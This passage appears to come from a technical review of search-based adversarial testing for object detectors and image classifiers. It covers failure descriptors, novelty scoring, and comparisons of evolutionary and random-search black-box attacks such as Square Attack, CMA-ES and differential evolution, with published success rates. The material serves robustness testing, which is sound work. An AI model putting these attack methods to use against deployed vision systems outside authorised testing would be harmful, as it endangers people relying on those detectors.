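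Published attacks don't provide a standard descriptor. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by outcome. Most make the detector miss objects, mislabel them or report objects that don't exist, but some shift the boxes, slow the detector down or cause a mixture of errors. Attacks also differ in how they define success. For example, one that changes labels uses an IoU cut-off of 0.3, while one that makes objects vanish uses 0.5.

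### What a descriptor can record

| Values in the descriptor | Failures it separates | Failures it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Count of each failure type | A missed object and a spurious one | A missed pedestrian and a missed cyclist |
| Count of each type for each class | A missed pedestrian and a missed cyclist | A pedestrian in the car's path and one on the pavement |
| Size and position of the object | A near pedestrian and a distant one | A missed object and a mislabelled one, unless it also records type |
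| Change in confidence | A slightly weakened detection and a nearly lost one | Weakened detections of different objects |
| Consequence for the system | A car that fails to brake and one that brakes needlessly | Different errors that have the same effect |

The simplest option is to count failures of each type. In *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested three detectors that find screws for a robot that takes laptops apart. Their evolutionary search, PROBE, adds a soft-edged coloured spot to each image. They counted missed, mislabelled and displaced objects, as well as ambiguous ones, for which the detector reports conflicting boxes.

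In each run, PROBE produced 40 altered versions of every image. For a detector trained only on images of black screws, 26.3% of the altered images caused a failure. The 40 versions of an image produced an average of about 7.2 mislabelled objects, 2.0 ambiguous ones, and fewer than one of each other type of failure. For a detector trained on images that included screw fixtures, only 10.4% did, and the most common failure was a displaced box, with an average of 2.7 per 40 versions. A developer would need to fix different things in the two detectors, which the failure rates alone don't show.

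PROBE minimised the confidence and IoU of correctly labelled boxes, along with the size of the change, but didn't search for a variety of failure types. If no box has the correct label, both detection scores are zero, whether the detector missed the screw or mislabelled it. After the search found one of these failures, finding the other wouldn't improve either score. A tester who wants both has to include the failure type in the descriptor.

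*Underwater Object Detection in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an older analysis tool that sorts the objects of each class by size into the smallest 10%, the next 20%, the middle 40%, the next 20% and the largest 10%. A tester can use the same bands, but they are relative to the class, so a "small" truck may be larger than a "large" pedestrian. For position, a few zones that matter to the application, such as the car's lane and the pavement, are usually more useful than pixel coordinates.

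A change in confidence can be informative even when no failure occurs. Isaku and colleagues sorted changes in confidence and in IoU into four bands: up to 0.01, up to 0.05, up to 0.10, and larger. For the detector trained on black screws, 17.8% of the altered images that caused no failure changed the confidence by more than 0.05, and 10.5% changed the IoU by more than 0.05. For the third detector, trained on screws and other objects, the figures were 9.8% and 17.5%. A descriptor should keep the two values separate because the black-screw detector was less stable in its confidence, while the third detector was less stable in its boxes. Isaku and colleagues advise having experts in the application choose the thresholds.

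Consequence is the most relevant option for a decision about deployment, but also the hardest to calculate. An error in finding screws can leave the robot's job incomplete, require a person to step in, or damage a component. To predict which, the tester has to know how the robot's software uses the boxes. Similarly, if a car's software tracks objects over several frames, missing a pedestrian in one frame may have no effect, but missing them in ten consecutive frames may cause a collision.

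The search can use fewer values than the tester wants to report. For example, it can use only failure type and class, while the program stores the detector's full output for each failure. The tester can later add size, position and consequence from that output without new queries.

Whichever values the tester chooses, the program should calculate them for each object before combining them for the image, because correct detections elsewhere can hide what went wrong with one object. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) grouped detectors' errors on ordinary photographs by probable cause. One group consisted of faces partly hidden by objects. When their program analyzed each face separately, eight of its ten best matches belonged to this group, compared with six when it analyzed whole images.

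### Four failures and their novelty scores

Suppose the descriptor counts missed, mislabelled, spurious and displaced objects, in that order, and a search on a street scene has found four failures.

- A: the detector misses a pedestrian.
- B: the detector misses a cyclist.
- C: the detector reports a traffic light that isn't there.
- D: the detector misses a pedestrian and labels a car as a truck.

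The distance between two failures is the sum of the absolute differences between their values. For A and D it is |1 − 1| + |0 − 1| + |0 − 0| + |0 − 0| = 1. A failure's novelty score is its average distance to its two nearest neighbours, and higher is better.

| Failure | Descriptor | Distances to the others | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | B 0, C 2, D 1 | 0.5 |
| B | (1, 0, 0, 0) | A 0, C 2, D 1 | 0.5 |
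| C | (0, 0, 1, 0) | A 2, B 2, D 3 | 2 |
| D | (1, 1, 0, 0) | A 1, B 1, C 3 | 1 |

A and B have the same descriptor, so novelty search would treat the missed cyclist as a repeat of the missed pedestrian. If the descriptor counts each failure type separately for each class, the distance between A and B rises from 0 to 2. The novelty scores become 1.5 for A and 2 for each of the others, so B now scores as high as C.

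The program should use the object's correct class for missed, mislabelled and displaced objects. A spurious box has no correct class, so the program has to use the label the detector reported. The new descriptor still doesn't record that the detector called the car a truck, so D would have the same values if the detector had called the car a pedestrian. A tester who cares about that difference has to record both the correct and the reported label for each mislabelled object.

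The scores measure how different a failure is but don't account for how dangerous it is. C has the highest novelty in the table, but for most cars, missing a pedestrian is worse than detecting a nonexistent traffic light. The search therefore still needs a fitness function to rank candidates with the same descriptor.

### The price of detail

If the descriptor records only whether each failure type is present, four types give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty combinations. Recording each type separately for three classes takes 12 yes-or-no values, which give 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 combinations. With one archive cell per combination, a search that finds 500 failing images can fill at most about 12% of the cells. Nearly every failure may then look new, so the number of filled cells would mostly reflect how long the search ran.

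The tester can reduce the number of cells without dropping the class, for example by recording which failure types and which classes occur, but not which type goes with which class. This leaves 15 × 7 = 105 combinations, but a missed pedestrian with a mislabelled car then falls in the same cell as a mislabelled pedestrian with a missed car.

Another way is to give each pair of type and class its own cell, for 12 cells in total, and let one image occupy several of them. Failure D would compete for both the "missed pedestrian" cell and the "mislabelled car" cell. Adding three size bands would bring the total to only 36. This archive doesn't show which failures tend to occur together, but the tester can find that out later from the stored outputs. Using 12 cells is sensible for a first test of a new detector.

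Zhang and colleagues provide evidence from detectors that finer descriptions aren't always better. They compared their method with *HiBug2* (2025), which tags the main object, the background and the whole image, then looks for combinations of tags associated with errors. Experts had already identified 21 kinds of detection error in the same images, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck.

| Method | Groups proposed | Share of groups that matched an expert's | Share of experts' groups found |
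|---|---|---|---|
| Tag combinations | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |
| Descriptions in sentences | 102 | 74% | 90% |

The sentences can describe a relationship, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", which separate tags for "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" don't capture. The comparison may somewhat favour the sentences, because the language model that judged the matches also helped write the sentences.

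No level of detail is right for every purpose, so it helps to report several. *DreamTest* (2026), which tests agents that learn by trial and error, groups failures by behaviour and reports how many groups each search covered, for every total from 2 to 40 groups. A detector test can report variety by failure type, by type and class, and by type, class and size. If one search finds more variety at all three levels, the conclusion doesn't depend on which level the tester chooses.

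Even a full archive covers only the differences the tester thought to record. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a 25-cell grid for attacks on models that grade reasoning, and warns that two attacks in the same cell may differ greatly and that new kinds of attack may fall outside the grid. Similarly, a detector archive with all 15 type combinations filled could still contain no failure on a pedestrian at night.

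### How a search can exploit the descriptor

Selection favours any change that raises the novelty score, even if the change is useless to the tester. With a detector, the easiest way to raise the score is often to add spurious boxes. Suppose three images have 10, 20 and 30 spurious boxes and no other errors. The third image differs from the other two by 20 and 10 boxes, so its novelty score is (20 + 10)/2 = 15, compared with 2 for failure C. The search would therefore keep adding boxes instead of looking for missed pedestrians.

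Winter and colleagues describe an attack called Daedalus, which makes a detector output a dense mass of false detections. It shrinks the predicted boxes until they no longer overlap, so non-maximum suppression doesn't remove them. Spurious boxes can also be much easier to produce than other errors, as they were for Square Attack in the BlackCAtt experiments.

Capping the count for each failure type prevents this. With a cap of two, images with 10, 20 and 30 spurious boxes all have the descriptor (0, 0, 2, 0), so the distance between them is zero. If many boxes could slow the system down, the tester should keep the cap and record the processing time separately.

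A search can also meet the definition of failure by shifting a box only slightly. If a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and the predicted box is the correct size but s pixels too far to the right, the IoU is (40 − s)/(40 + s). At 13 pixels the IoU is 0.51 and the detection counts as correct, but at 14 pixels it is 0.48 and the program records a displaced box. If the box was already 13 pixels too far right in the unaltered image, moving it one more pixel to the right counts as a failure.

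A minimum severity rule closes this loophole. The program could record a displaced box only if its IoU is below 0.4 and at least 0.1 lower than on the unaltered image. The box in the example would have to be 18 pixels off to meet both conditions. Missed and spurious objects need a similar margin around the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, an object could count as missed only if its confidence is below 0.4, and a box as spurious only if its confidence is above 0.6.

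A small shift in a box can also change the descriptor sharply if it crosses the boundary between error types. When the box is shifted by 32 pixels, its IoU is 0.11 and the descriptor is (0, 0, 0, 1). At 33 pixels, the IoU is 0.096, below the cut-off of 0.1, so the program records a missed pedestrian and a spurious one, giving the descriptor (1, 0, 1, 0). The distance between these two descriptors is 3, which is more than the distance between a missed pedestrian and a nonexistent traffic light.

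To prevent this, the program can match errors before counting them. If a missed object and a spurious box have the same label and are close together, for example within one object width, the program records them as one displaced object. The tester also has to decide how to count duplicates. PROBE counts a second box for the same object as an ambiguous detection, while Bolya and colleagues give duplicates their own category. If the program instead counts each duplicate as spurious, the search can raise its novelty score without creating a false object anywhere in the scene.

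Continuous values are easy for the search to exploit because almost any change to the input produces a different value. If the descriptor includes the exact confidence, the search can collect images in which the detector's confidence in one pedestrian is 0.31, 0.35 and 0.39, and count them as different failures. Rounding the values into bands makes these three count as the same failure. Failing inputs can also be near-copies of one another. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) warns that two failing scenes may differ only in a slight turn of a piece of luggage.

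The scale of each measurement also affects the distance between failures. Suppose the tester adds the object's horizontal position in pixels to the four counts. Two missed pedestrians 300 pixels apart are then 300 units apart, while a missed object and a spurious one at the same position are 2 units apart. The search would collect the same failure at every position in the image. Dividing the position by the width of a 1,280-pixel frame reduces the 300 units to 0.23.

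The tester should fix these scales and weights before the main run, because changing them afterwards could make almost any set of failures look varied. Weights can come from the detector's errors on ordinary images. Bolya and colleagues measure how much average precision would rise if the detector stopped making one type of error. They prefer this to plain counts because a false detection with low confidence lowers accuracy less than one with high confidence. Each measurement must start from the detector's original output, since correcting another type of error first changes the result. These weights reflect each type's effect on accuracy, so a tester who cares about danger needs different ones.

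A short pilot run is a good way to find loopholes. The tester looks at the ten failures with the highest novelty scores. If they all show the same kind of error, the descriptor needs another rule, which the tester can add before starting the main run with an empty archive.

### Choosing values that people recognise

A descriptor is useful only if its values correspond to differences that people can see. In *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) describe a procedure for finding such values. Their tool, DeepHyperion-CS, is a version of MAP-Elites that favours parents whose earlier children entered the archive. They applied it to a handwritten-digit classifier and a lane-keeping system in a driving simulator.

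1. Several people look at sample inputs independently. They name the features that seem important and rate each one on a five-point scale.
2. They meet to agree on what each feature means.
3. They rate a larger set of inputs using the agreed definitions.
4. The researchers write a formula for each feature and keep it only if its results correlate with the ratings.

For the digits, three people examined 30 images in the first step and then rated 600. The table shows how often two people's first-step ratings of an image were within one point of each other, and how well the formula's results correlated with the later ratings. Rotation came up only at the meeting, where everyone agreed on its meaning.

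| Feature | What the formula measures | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Discontinuity | Total length of the gaps between strokes | 100% | 0.90 |
| Rotation | Angle of the digit's main direction | Agreed at the meeting | 0.43 |
| Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |

Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped smoothness because people only partly agreed on it and the formula didn't measure what they saw. Without this check against people's judgments, the search would have filled cells that meant nothing to a person looking at the digits. All three road-shape formulas passed the same check, with correlations of about 0.6 in absolute value.

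They also stop an input's fitness at −0.1 (low is better) once it causes an error, however confident the wrong answer is. An input that causes an error already in the archive therefore can't replace the stored one just by being more extreme. They fix the scale of each feature before the run because changing it during the search would change which candidates compete for the same cell.

Their rule of thumb is to use more than 25 intervals along each feature. Two features would then give over 625 cells, which is reasonable for continuous quantities such as boldness. The rule doesn't apply to counts of failure types, which have only a few possible values.

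After several runs, they calculate the share of inputs in each cell that caused an error. They highlight a cell if this share exceeds 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 65%. With a 95% interval, a cell where every input failed needs at least eight inputs to be highlighted, so three failures out of three isn't yet good evidence of a weakness.

These experiments didn't include a detector, and most of the features describe the input, not the errors in the output. The procedure should still work for features that describe the output. A tester could show three people 30 failing outputs from a pilot run, with the boxes drawn on the images, and ask how the outputs differ. If people disagree about whether a box is "displaced", or the program labels it differently than they do, the tester should change the labeling rule before the main run.

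### Whether varied failures reveal more faults

Varied failures are useful to a developer if they have different causes, which testers call faults. Most research on whether they do concerns image classifiers. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) estimated the number of faults by grouping misclassified images. They extracted features from each image with a separate network, added the correct label and the classifier's wrong one, and used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups. For one classifier of small photographs, this sorted about 3,500 errors into 177 clusters, with a few outliers.

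They then checked whether the images in a cluster shared a cause. For each of the ten largest clusters, they retrained the classifier with 85% of the cluster's images and tested it on the rest. The retrained classifier correctly classified 69% of these held-out images, compared with 30% of the images in other clusters. The clusters therefore correspond to partly separate faults, although fixing one also helped with others.

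Their best measure of a test set's variety was geometric diversity. If V is a table with one row of feature values for each image, the measure is

G = det(V Vᵀ),

the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two rows of length 1, G is 1 if they are at right angles, 0.36 if their cosine similarity is 0.8, and 0 if they are identical.

For four of the six classifiers, this measure had a correlation of between 0.25 and 0.39 with the number of faults a test set revealed. More varied test sets tended to reveal more faults, but a correlation of 0.3 leaves about 91% of the variation in rank unexplained. Measures of how many neurons the tests activated showed no consistent relationship with the number of faults.

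Geometric diversity doesn't suit short output descriptors. In the street scene, A and B have identical descriptors, so G is zero for the whole set, even though C and D are different. Removing B raises G to 1. Any five failures also give zero, because five descriptors of four values each can't be linearly independent. The average distance to the nearest neighbours doesn't have this problem.

Variety works better when combined with a measure of likely failure. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) used an evolutionary search to choose images that were both varied and likely to confuse the classifier. The chosen sets revealed more faults than those of any other method tested, with a lead of up to four percentage points over the second best. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) tested driving agents, adding variety as a second objective to a search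 that had looked only for failures. The new search found up to 83% more distinct failures in a self-driving agent and up to 40% more in a parking agent.

These studies measure success by counting clusters or distinct failures, so the results depend on how well the groups match real faults. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, tested this by deliberately creating a fault. They mislabeled training images with bright edges, about 10% of the total, and trained a traffic-sign classifier on them. They then generated images that were difficult for the classifier and clustered them using 16 numbers describing each image.

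For one type of sign, the normal classifier's clusters were all more than 1.09 from the point representing the planted fault. The faulty classifier produced a cluster of 385 images only 0.41 away, and the cluster's central image had bright edges. Clustering had found the fault without any prior information about it. However, Speth and colleagues chose a fault that they knew the 16 numbers could represent. Their image generator also produced only blurred images for a dataset with 100 classes, so it would probably do poorly on whole street scenes.

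Clustering remains a common way to estimate faults in classifiers, and *CAFD* (2026) uses the method that Aghababaeyan and colleagues developed. To adapt it to a detector, a tester could crop the area around each error and cluster the errors using the crops, failure type and labels. Clustering whole images would group them by scenery and put errors on different objects in the same cluster.

Two detector studies suggest that sorting failures is useful. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector using one of their groups of failures, bicycles partly hidden by a person. Training on all images of bicycles raised the average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6, while giving more weight to images that matched this description raised it to 33.6. The second approach also used a different training method, which may account for part of the gain. Winter and colleagues found that training on a mixture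 of strong attacks with different aims, such as moving boxes and changing labels, made detectors more robust than training on any single attack. Neither study tested whether rewarding variety during an evolutionary search reveals more of a detector's faults.

The failure type may also suggest the wrong cause. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) reports that the errors Bolya and colleagues' tool classifies as displaced boxes come mainly from the part of the detector that chooses labels. For example, a detector may propose a well-placed box for a pedestrian but give it too low a score, so only a badly placed box remains in the output. A developer who tried to improve box placement would then be working on the wrong part of the detector.

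A tester can look for the cause of a failure by changing one property of the scene at a time, as *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) does with generated images. If changing only the lighting corrects both a missed pedestrian and a misplaced box around a cyclist, the two failures probably have a common cause, even though their descriptors differ.

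## Choosing the search algorithm, baseline and query budget

Once the tester has fixed the region, the range and the fitness function, several algorithms can run the search, and they use the same query budget differently. With 10,000 queries, a population of 25 can run for 400 generations, while a single-candidate search can try almost 10,000 changes in sequence, building on each success. A population is therefore worth using only if it finds better changes, escapes local optima or returns more than one failure.

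### How each algorithm proposes its next input

| Algorithm | Next input | What it uses from the scores | Effect of searching more values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | A mix of two parents, with random changes | The ranking, or the gaps if it uses softmax | One score has to cover more changes |
| Differential evolution | One candidate plus a scaled difference between two others | Whether the child beats its parent | A small population offers few directions |
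| (1+1) evolution strategy | The only candidate plus random noise | Whether the new version is better | Most noise has little effect |
| Natural evolution strategy (NES) | Random samples around a centre, which then moves | The score values | Each step needs more samples |
| CMA-ES | Samples from a normal distribution fitted to the best recent candidates | The ranking | Memory grows with the square of the number of values |
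| Square Attack | The only candidate with one square changed | Whether the new version is better | Each square still changes many values together |

All six need a graded score. With label-only access, the size of the change has to take its place.

Differential evolution picks three candidates at random, a, b and c, and calculates a + F × (b − c) for each value. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella set F to 0.8 in *On the Strengths of Pure Evolutionary Algorithms in Generating Adversarial Examples* (2023). If the three candidates have changed a pixel value by +4, +6 and +1, the new change is 4 + 0.8 × (6 − 1) = +8. The child takes this value with probability CR, here 0.9, and otherwise keeps its parent's value.

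The steps shrink as the candidates become more alike. If the three changes are +4, +5 and +4, the formula gives +4.8, and if every candidate has the same value, the formula can't alter it. The differences among 20 candidates span at most 19 independent directions. Keeping some of the parent's values adds more directions, but a small population still covers little of the search space for an image with 150,528 values.

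A (1+1) evolution strategy adds random noise to its one candidate and keeps the result if it scores better. A common rule enlarges the noise when more than a fifth of attempts succeed and reduces it when fewer do. NES instead estimates a gradient by averaging random noise samples weighted by their scores, then moves the centre of its sampling distribution in that direction.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also samples around a centre, but it learns how far to step and in which directions. If raising two parameters together has helped, the algorithm starts to sample more candidates in which both rise. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) describes the current version, which moves the centre to a weighted average of the candidates, with more weight on those ranked higher.

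To learn which values should change together, the full version of the algorithm stores a number for every pair of values. A 32 by 32 colour grid has 3,072 values and needs about 4.7 million numbers. A 299 by 299 colour image would need 36 billion, or 288 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The diagonal version stores only one number per value, so it can handle large images but can't learn which values should change together.

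*Square Attack* (2019) introduced a random search that keeps one candidate and changes a randomly placed square at each step. Almost all its changes stay at the edge of the perturbation range. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, as *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) explains. For images, the attack starts from vertical stripes, to which convolutional networks are especially vulnerable.

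### Three evolution strategies on the same task

*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared a (1+1) strategy, NES and CMA-ES on ImageNet classifiers. Each method evolved a 32 by 32 grid of noise, enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives their success rates on ResNet-50.

| Task | (1+1) | NES | CMA-ES |
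|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, L-infinity limit 0.01 | 22.1% | 35.7% | 83.5% |
| Any wrong label, limit 0.03 | 48.6% | 71.0% | 99.6% |
| Any wrong label, limit 0.05 | 70.7% | 89.8% | 99.9% |
| Any wrong label, limit 0.09 | 95.3% | 98.9% | 100% |
| A chosen wrong label | 6.2% | 4.2% | 77.1% |

The choice of algorithm mattered most when the task was hard. At a limit of 0.05, the medians were only 17, 19 and 21 queries, so about half of the images needed hardly any search. Qiu and colleagues drew the starting noise with a standard deviation of 1 and clipped it to the limit. If they used pixel values from 0 to 1, about 96% of the noise values started at the limit, in solid blocks of seven by seven pixels, and random noise of this kind is already a strong attack.

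The (1+1) strategy either succeeded quickly or got stuck. Its successful runs took 89 queries on average, compared with 281 for CMA-ES. Including failed runs, which used the whole budget, raises the averages to 2,994 for the (1+1) strategy and 294 for CMA-ES.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the population may explain the advantage of CMA-ES, but say that this needs more research. Their experiment doesn't isolate the population's effect, because CMA-ES also adapts its step size and search directions. In that experiment, NES had a population of 1, so it estimated each gradient from a single random sample. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) gave NES 50 samples per step. With the same network design and limit, NES failed on 0.2% of images, compared with 10.2% in the earlier experiment, although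 other settings also differed.

### Does a population improve on Square Attack?

QuEry Attack, a 2022 genetic algorithm by Lapid and colleagues, is useful for this question because it combines the striped start and square changes of Square Attack with a population of 70, crossover and tournament selection. It chooses each parent by drawing 25 candidates at random and taking the best, so the best candidate in the population has a 36% chance of being selected each time, regardless of how much fitter it is than the others.

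Lapid and colleagues tested both attacks on 200 images from each dataset, with up to 84,000 queries for ImageNet and 42,000 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the results at their tightest limit, 6 grey levels.

| Images and network | QuEry Attack success | Median queries | Square Attack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 276 | 99.0% | 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 100% | 211 | 99.0% | 248 |
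| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 100% | 77 | 100% | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 | 91.0% | 428 | 95.5% | 776 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 565 | 87.0% | 449 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 95.5% | 741 | 88.5% | 890 |

The two attacks perform almost equally well on ImageNet. The median run took 276 queries, so half of the runs ended by the fourth generation and crossover had little time to contribute. With wider limits, the median run succeeded within the first 70 queries, before any crossover.

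The CIFAR-10 results look better for the genetic algorithm, but the baseline, Square Attack, may not have worked properly. On Inception-v3, its success rate rose from 89.5% to 95.5% when the perturbation limit was reduced from 24 grey levels to 6. The rate should have fallen, because a smaller limit makes the attack harder. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) reports 100% success for Square Attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images, though with different settings.

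Roith and colleagues provide a second test. Their main method, consensus-based optimisation, moves a population towards an average that gives better candidates more weight, and adds noise that shrinks as the candidates converge. They tested it on 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet photographs, using squares in two ways, and took the Square Attack figures from its original publication. The query figures cover only successful attacks.

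| Method | Inception-v3: failed, mean queries | ResNet-50: failed, mean queries | VGG-16: failed, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 candidates, each with 50 evolving squares | 20.9%, 380 | 9.5%, 293 | 4.5%, 182 |
| 10 candidates, adding random squares | 1.2%, 227 | 0.0%, 96 | 0.0%, 40 |
| Square Attack, one candidate | 0.3%, 197 | 0.0%, 73 | 0.0%, 31 |

Changing how the search makes its squares reduced the failure rate on Inception-v3 from 20.9% to 1.2%, but using ten candidates instead of one did not help. So when the goal is any wrong label on an ordinary image classifier, how the search changes the image matters more than how many candidates it uses.

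### Where a population helps

The one-pixel attack gives a different result. Roith and colleagues ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 queries per image for the first two networks and 40,000 for AlexNet. The table shows the success rates.

| Algorithm | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| Consensus-based optimisation | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
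| (1+1) with occasional large jumps | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| NES | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

Moving a pixel slightly can change its effect completely, so the score gives little guidance about where to move it next. A population can try many positions at once, while a single candidate tends to stay near the first position that helps. On Inception-v3 and VGG-16, the successful (1+1) runs took about 30 queries on average, while the other runs continued for thousands of queries without success. Restarting the single candidate every few hundred queries might have closed part of the gap, but Roith and colleagues didn't test this.

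The ranking of algorithms also changes when the attack is targeted. When any wrong label counted as success, consensus-based optimisation needed far fewer queries than NES. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with a low-resolution grid and up to 100,000 queries, it failed on 3.5% of images and NES on 1.7%. Full CMA-ES failed on none and used 6,662 queries on average, fewer than either, according to figures that Roith and colleagues quote from earlier work. A tester therefore shouldn't choose an algorithm for a targeted search based on untargeted results.

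CMA-ES doesn't always succeed alone. In *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025), CMA-ES made fast early progress on an ImageNet model but didn't find a satisfactory adversarial example. It did give a gradient-estimating method a good starting point.

### Comparisons from 2026

Square Attack is still a common reference. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that it belongs to AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing robustness. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) found that a new attack, RIBA, performed about as well as Square Attack overall and clearly better on a small CIFAR-10 network. On Inception-v3, Square Attack needed fewer queries for most images, but RIBA did better on the hard ones.

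RIBA also had a much lower median on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which suggests that the striped start suits convolutional networks but not transformers. Anyone testing a transformer should try Square Attack with a striped start and with a random one.

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compared a genetic algorithm, four versions of differential evolution and two other methods. Each method used a population of 500, ran for up to 500 iterations with the default settings of one software library, and could change every pixel. At a limit of 0.2 with a small penalty on the size of the change, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 97% of CIFAR-10 images, and the versions of differential evolution succeeded on 66% to 90%.

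These figures are weak evidence of what the algorithms can do. Without the penalty, nearly all successes came at the first step, and up to 499 further iterations added almost none. The penalty rewards smaller changes, not errors, yet at a limit of 0.1 it raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 25% to 61%. The experiment also did not compare the algorithms with Square Attack or random search. Zarzecki and Arabas describe the effect of the optimiser on score-based attacks as under-explored.

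New forms of crossover may still affect the choice of algorithm. *MoCo-EA* (2026) replaces the random mixing of two parents with a curved path between them and reports success within a handful of generations, compared with hundreds for an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. Fewer generations doesn't necessarily mean fewer queries, though, and any evaluations used to find the path should count toward the query budget.

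### What a fair baseline shares

Chan and Cheng compared EvoAttack with a random search and found that the random search did poorly. However, the random search could change pixels anywhere in the image, while EvoAttack changed only those inside detected boxes. In a wide street scene, a pedestrian's box may cover only 0.4% of the image, so about four of 1,000 random pixels would fall inside it. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of restricting changes to the boxes and using evolution.

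A fair baseline shares five things with the search under test.

- **Region:** both may change the same pixels or parameters.
- **Range:** both have the same limit, in the same norm.
- **Start:** both begin from the same kind of noise, stripes or existing failure.
- **Stopping rule:** both stop at the first success, or both continue to improve it.
- **Queries:** both have the same maximum, and every evaluation counts.

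The 2023 experiment by Bartlett and colleagues shows how easily a comparison can become uneven. They tested two forms of differential evolution against BMI-FGSM, which uses evolution to estimate the signs of gradients. On 50 images and the VGG-16 network, their methods found an adversarial example for every image in at least one of ten runs, while BMI-FGSM did so for only 11 images.

Each method was limited to 20 candidates and 400 generations, but Bartlett and colleagues describe BMI-FGSM as needing hundreds of candidates and thousands of iterations. Its software also appears to have prepared the images wrongly, since it classified an unaltered photograph of a grey fox as a garbage truck and recorded a success after zero generations for one image.

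The methods also changed the images differently. Differential evolution altered an average of 54 to 67 pixels by large amounts, while BMI-FGSM altered 8,872 pixels slightly. Counting changed pixels therefore favours differential evolution, whereas an L-infinity limit would favour BMI-FGSM. The run times aren't comparable either, because BMI-FGSM ran without a graphics processor.

To find out whether evolution earns its queries, a tester can run four versions of the search on the same images:

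1. the full algorithm
2. the same algorithm without crossover
3. a single candidate with the same mutations, restarted whenever it stalls
4. independent random samples from the same region and range

If the first version does no better than the second, crossover adds nothing on this task. If the third matches both, the population adds nothing either. In QuEry Attack, a third of the new candidates in each generation come from crossover without mutation. The program can also log how often these candidates beat both parents. If they almost never do, those queries would be better used for mutations.

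### One objective, then a clean-up

In *Multi-objective differential evolution in the generation of adversarial examples*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2024) later compared five versions of differential evolution that started the same way and used the same operators for adding, deleting and changing pixels. They used 150 images and five networks, with ten runs for each combination. Each run used 20 candidates for up to 600 generations. All five versions minimised the classifier's confidence margin, and four also minimised the number of changed pixels.

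The single-objective version succeeded most often and was the fastest. A version based on NSGA-II changed the fewest pixels. One based on MOEA/D also had a median success rate of 100%, but changed by far the most pixels.

Afterwards, a program moved the changed pixels step by step towards their original colours and kept each step if the image still fooled the classifier. On one photograph of a spaniel, this reduced the number of changed pixels from 28 to 3 for the single-objective version, from 16 to 2 for NSGA-II and from 6,098 to 3 for MOEA/D. The first two reductions took 85 and 47 rounds, and the last took 7,739. A tester who wants small changes can therefore search for a failure first and reduce the changes later, provided the first search doesn't change thousands of pixels.

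Bartlett and colleagues noticed that many of the changed pixels drifted towards black. Their formula may contribute to this. When a pixel has been changed in one candidate but not in the three others, the program treats it as black in all three, so the formula returns black. A new implementation could use random colours instead. Neither of their two experiments tested a search that used the same operators with only one candidate, so they don't show whether the population was necessary.

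### Working out the query budget

A search with N candidates per generation makes at most N × G queries over G generations, or N + (G − 1) × (N − 1) if the program reuses the elite's score. For 16 candidates and 100 generations, reusing the score lowers the maximum from 1,600 queries to 1,501.

The next table gives the maximum for several searches, assuming 20 milliseconds per query and no batching. TM-EVO also queries the detector when it tries to remove noise, and the third row assumes one such query per candidate.

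| Search | Queries per image | Time per image | 100 images, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAttack, 16 candidates for 2,000 generations | 32,000 | 10.7 minutes | 89 hours |
| TM-EVO, 32 candidates for 400 generations | 12,800 | 4.3 minutes | 36 hours |
| TM-EVO with noise-removal checks | 25,600 | 8.5 minutes | 71 hours |
| One candidate for 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 3.3 minutes | 28 hours |

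Each separate goal needs its own search, so the query count and running time grow with the number of goals. If each of 100 images contains five pedestrians and the tester looks for three kinds of failure for each pedestrian, the test needs 1,500 searches. At 12,800 queries per search, running each search once takes 19.2 million queries, or about 107 hours. If the model's outputs are random, each score may require several queries.

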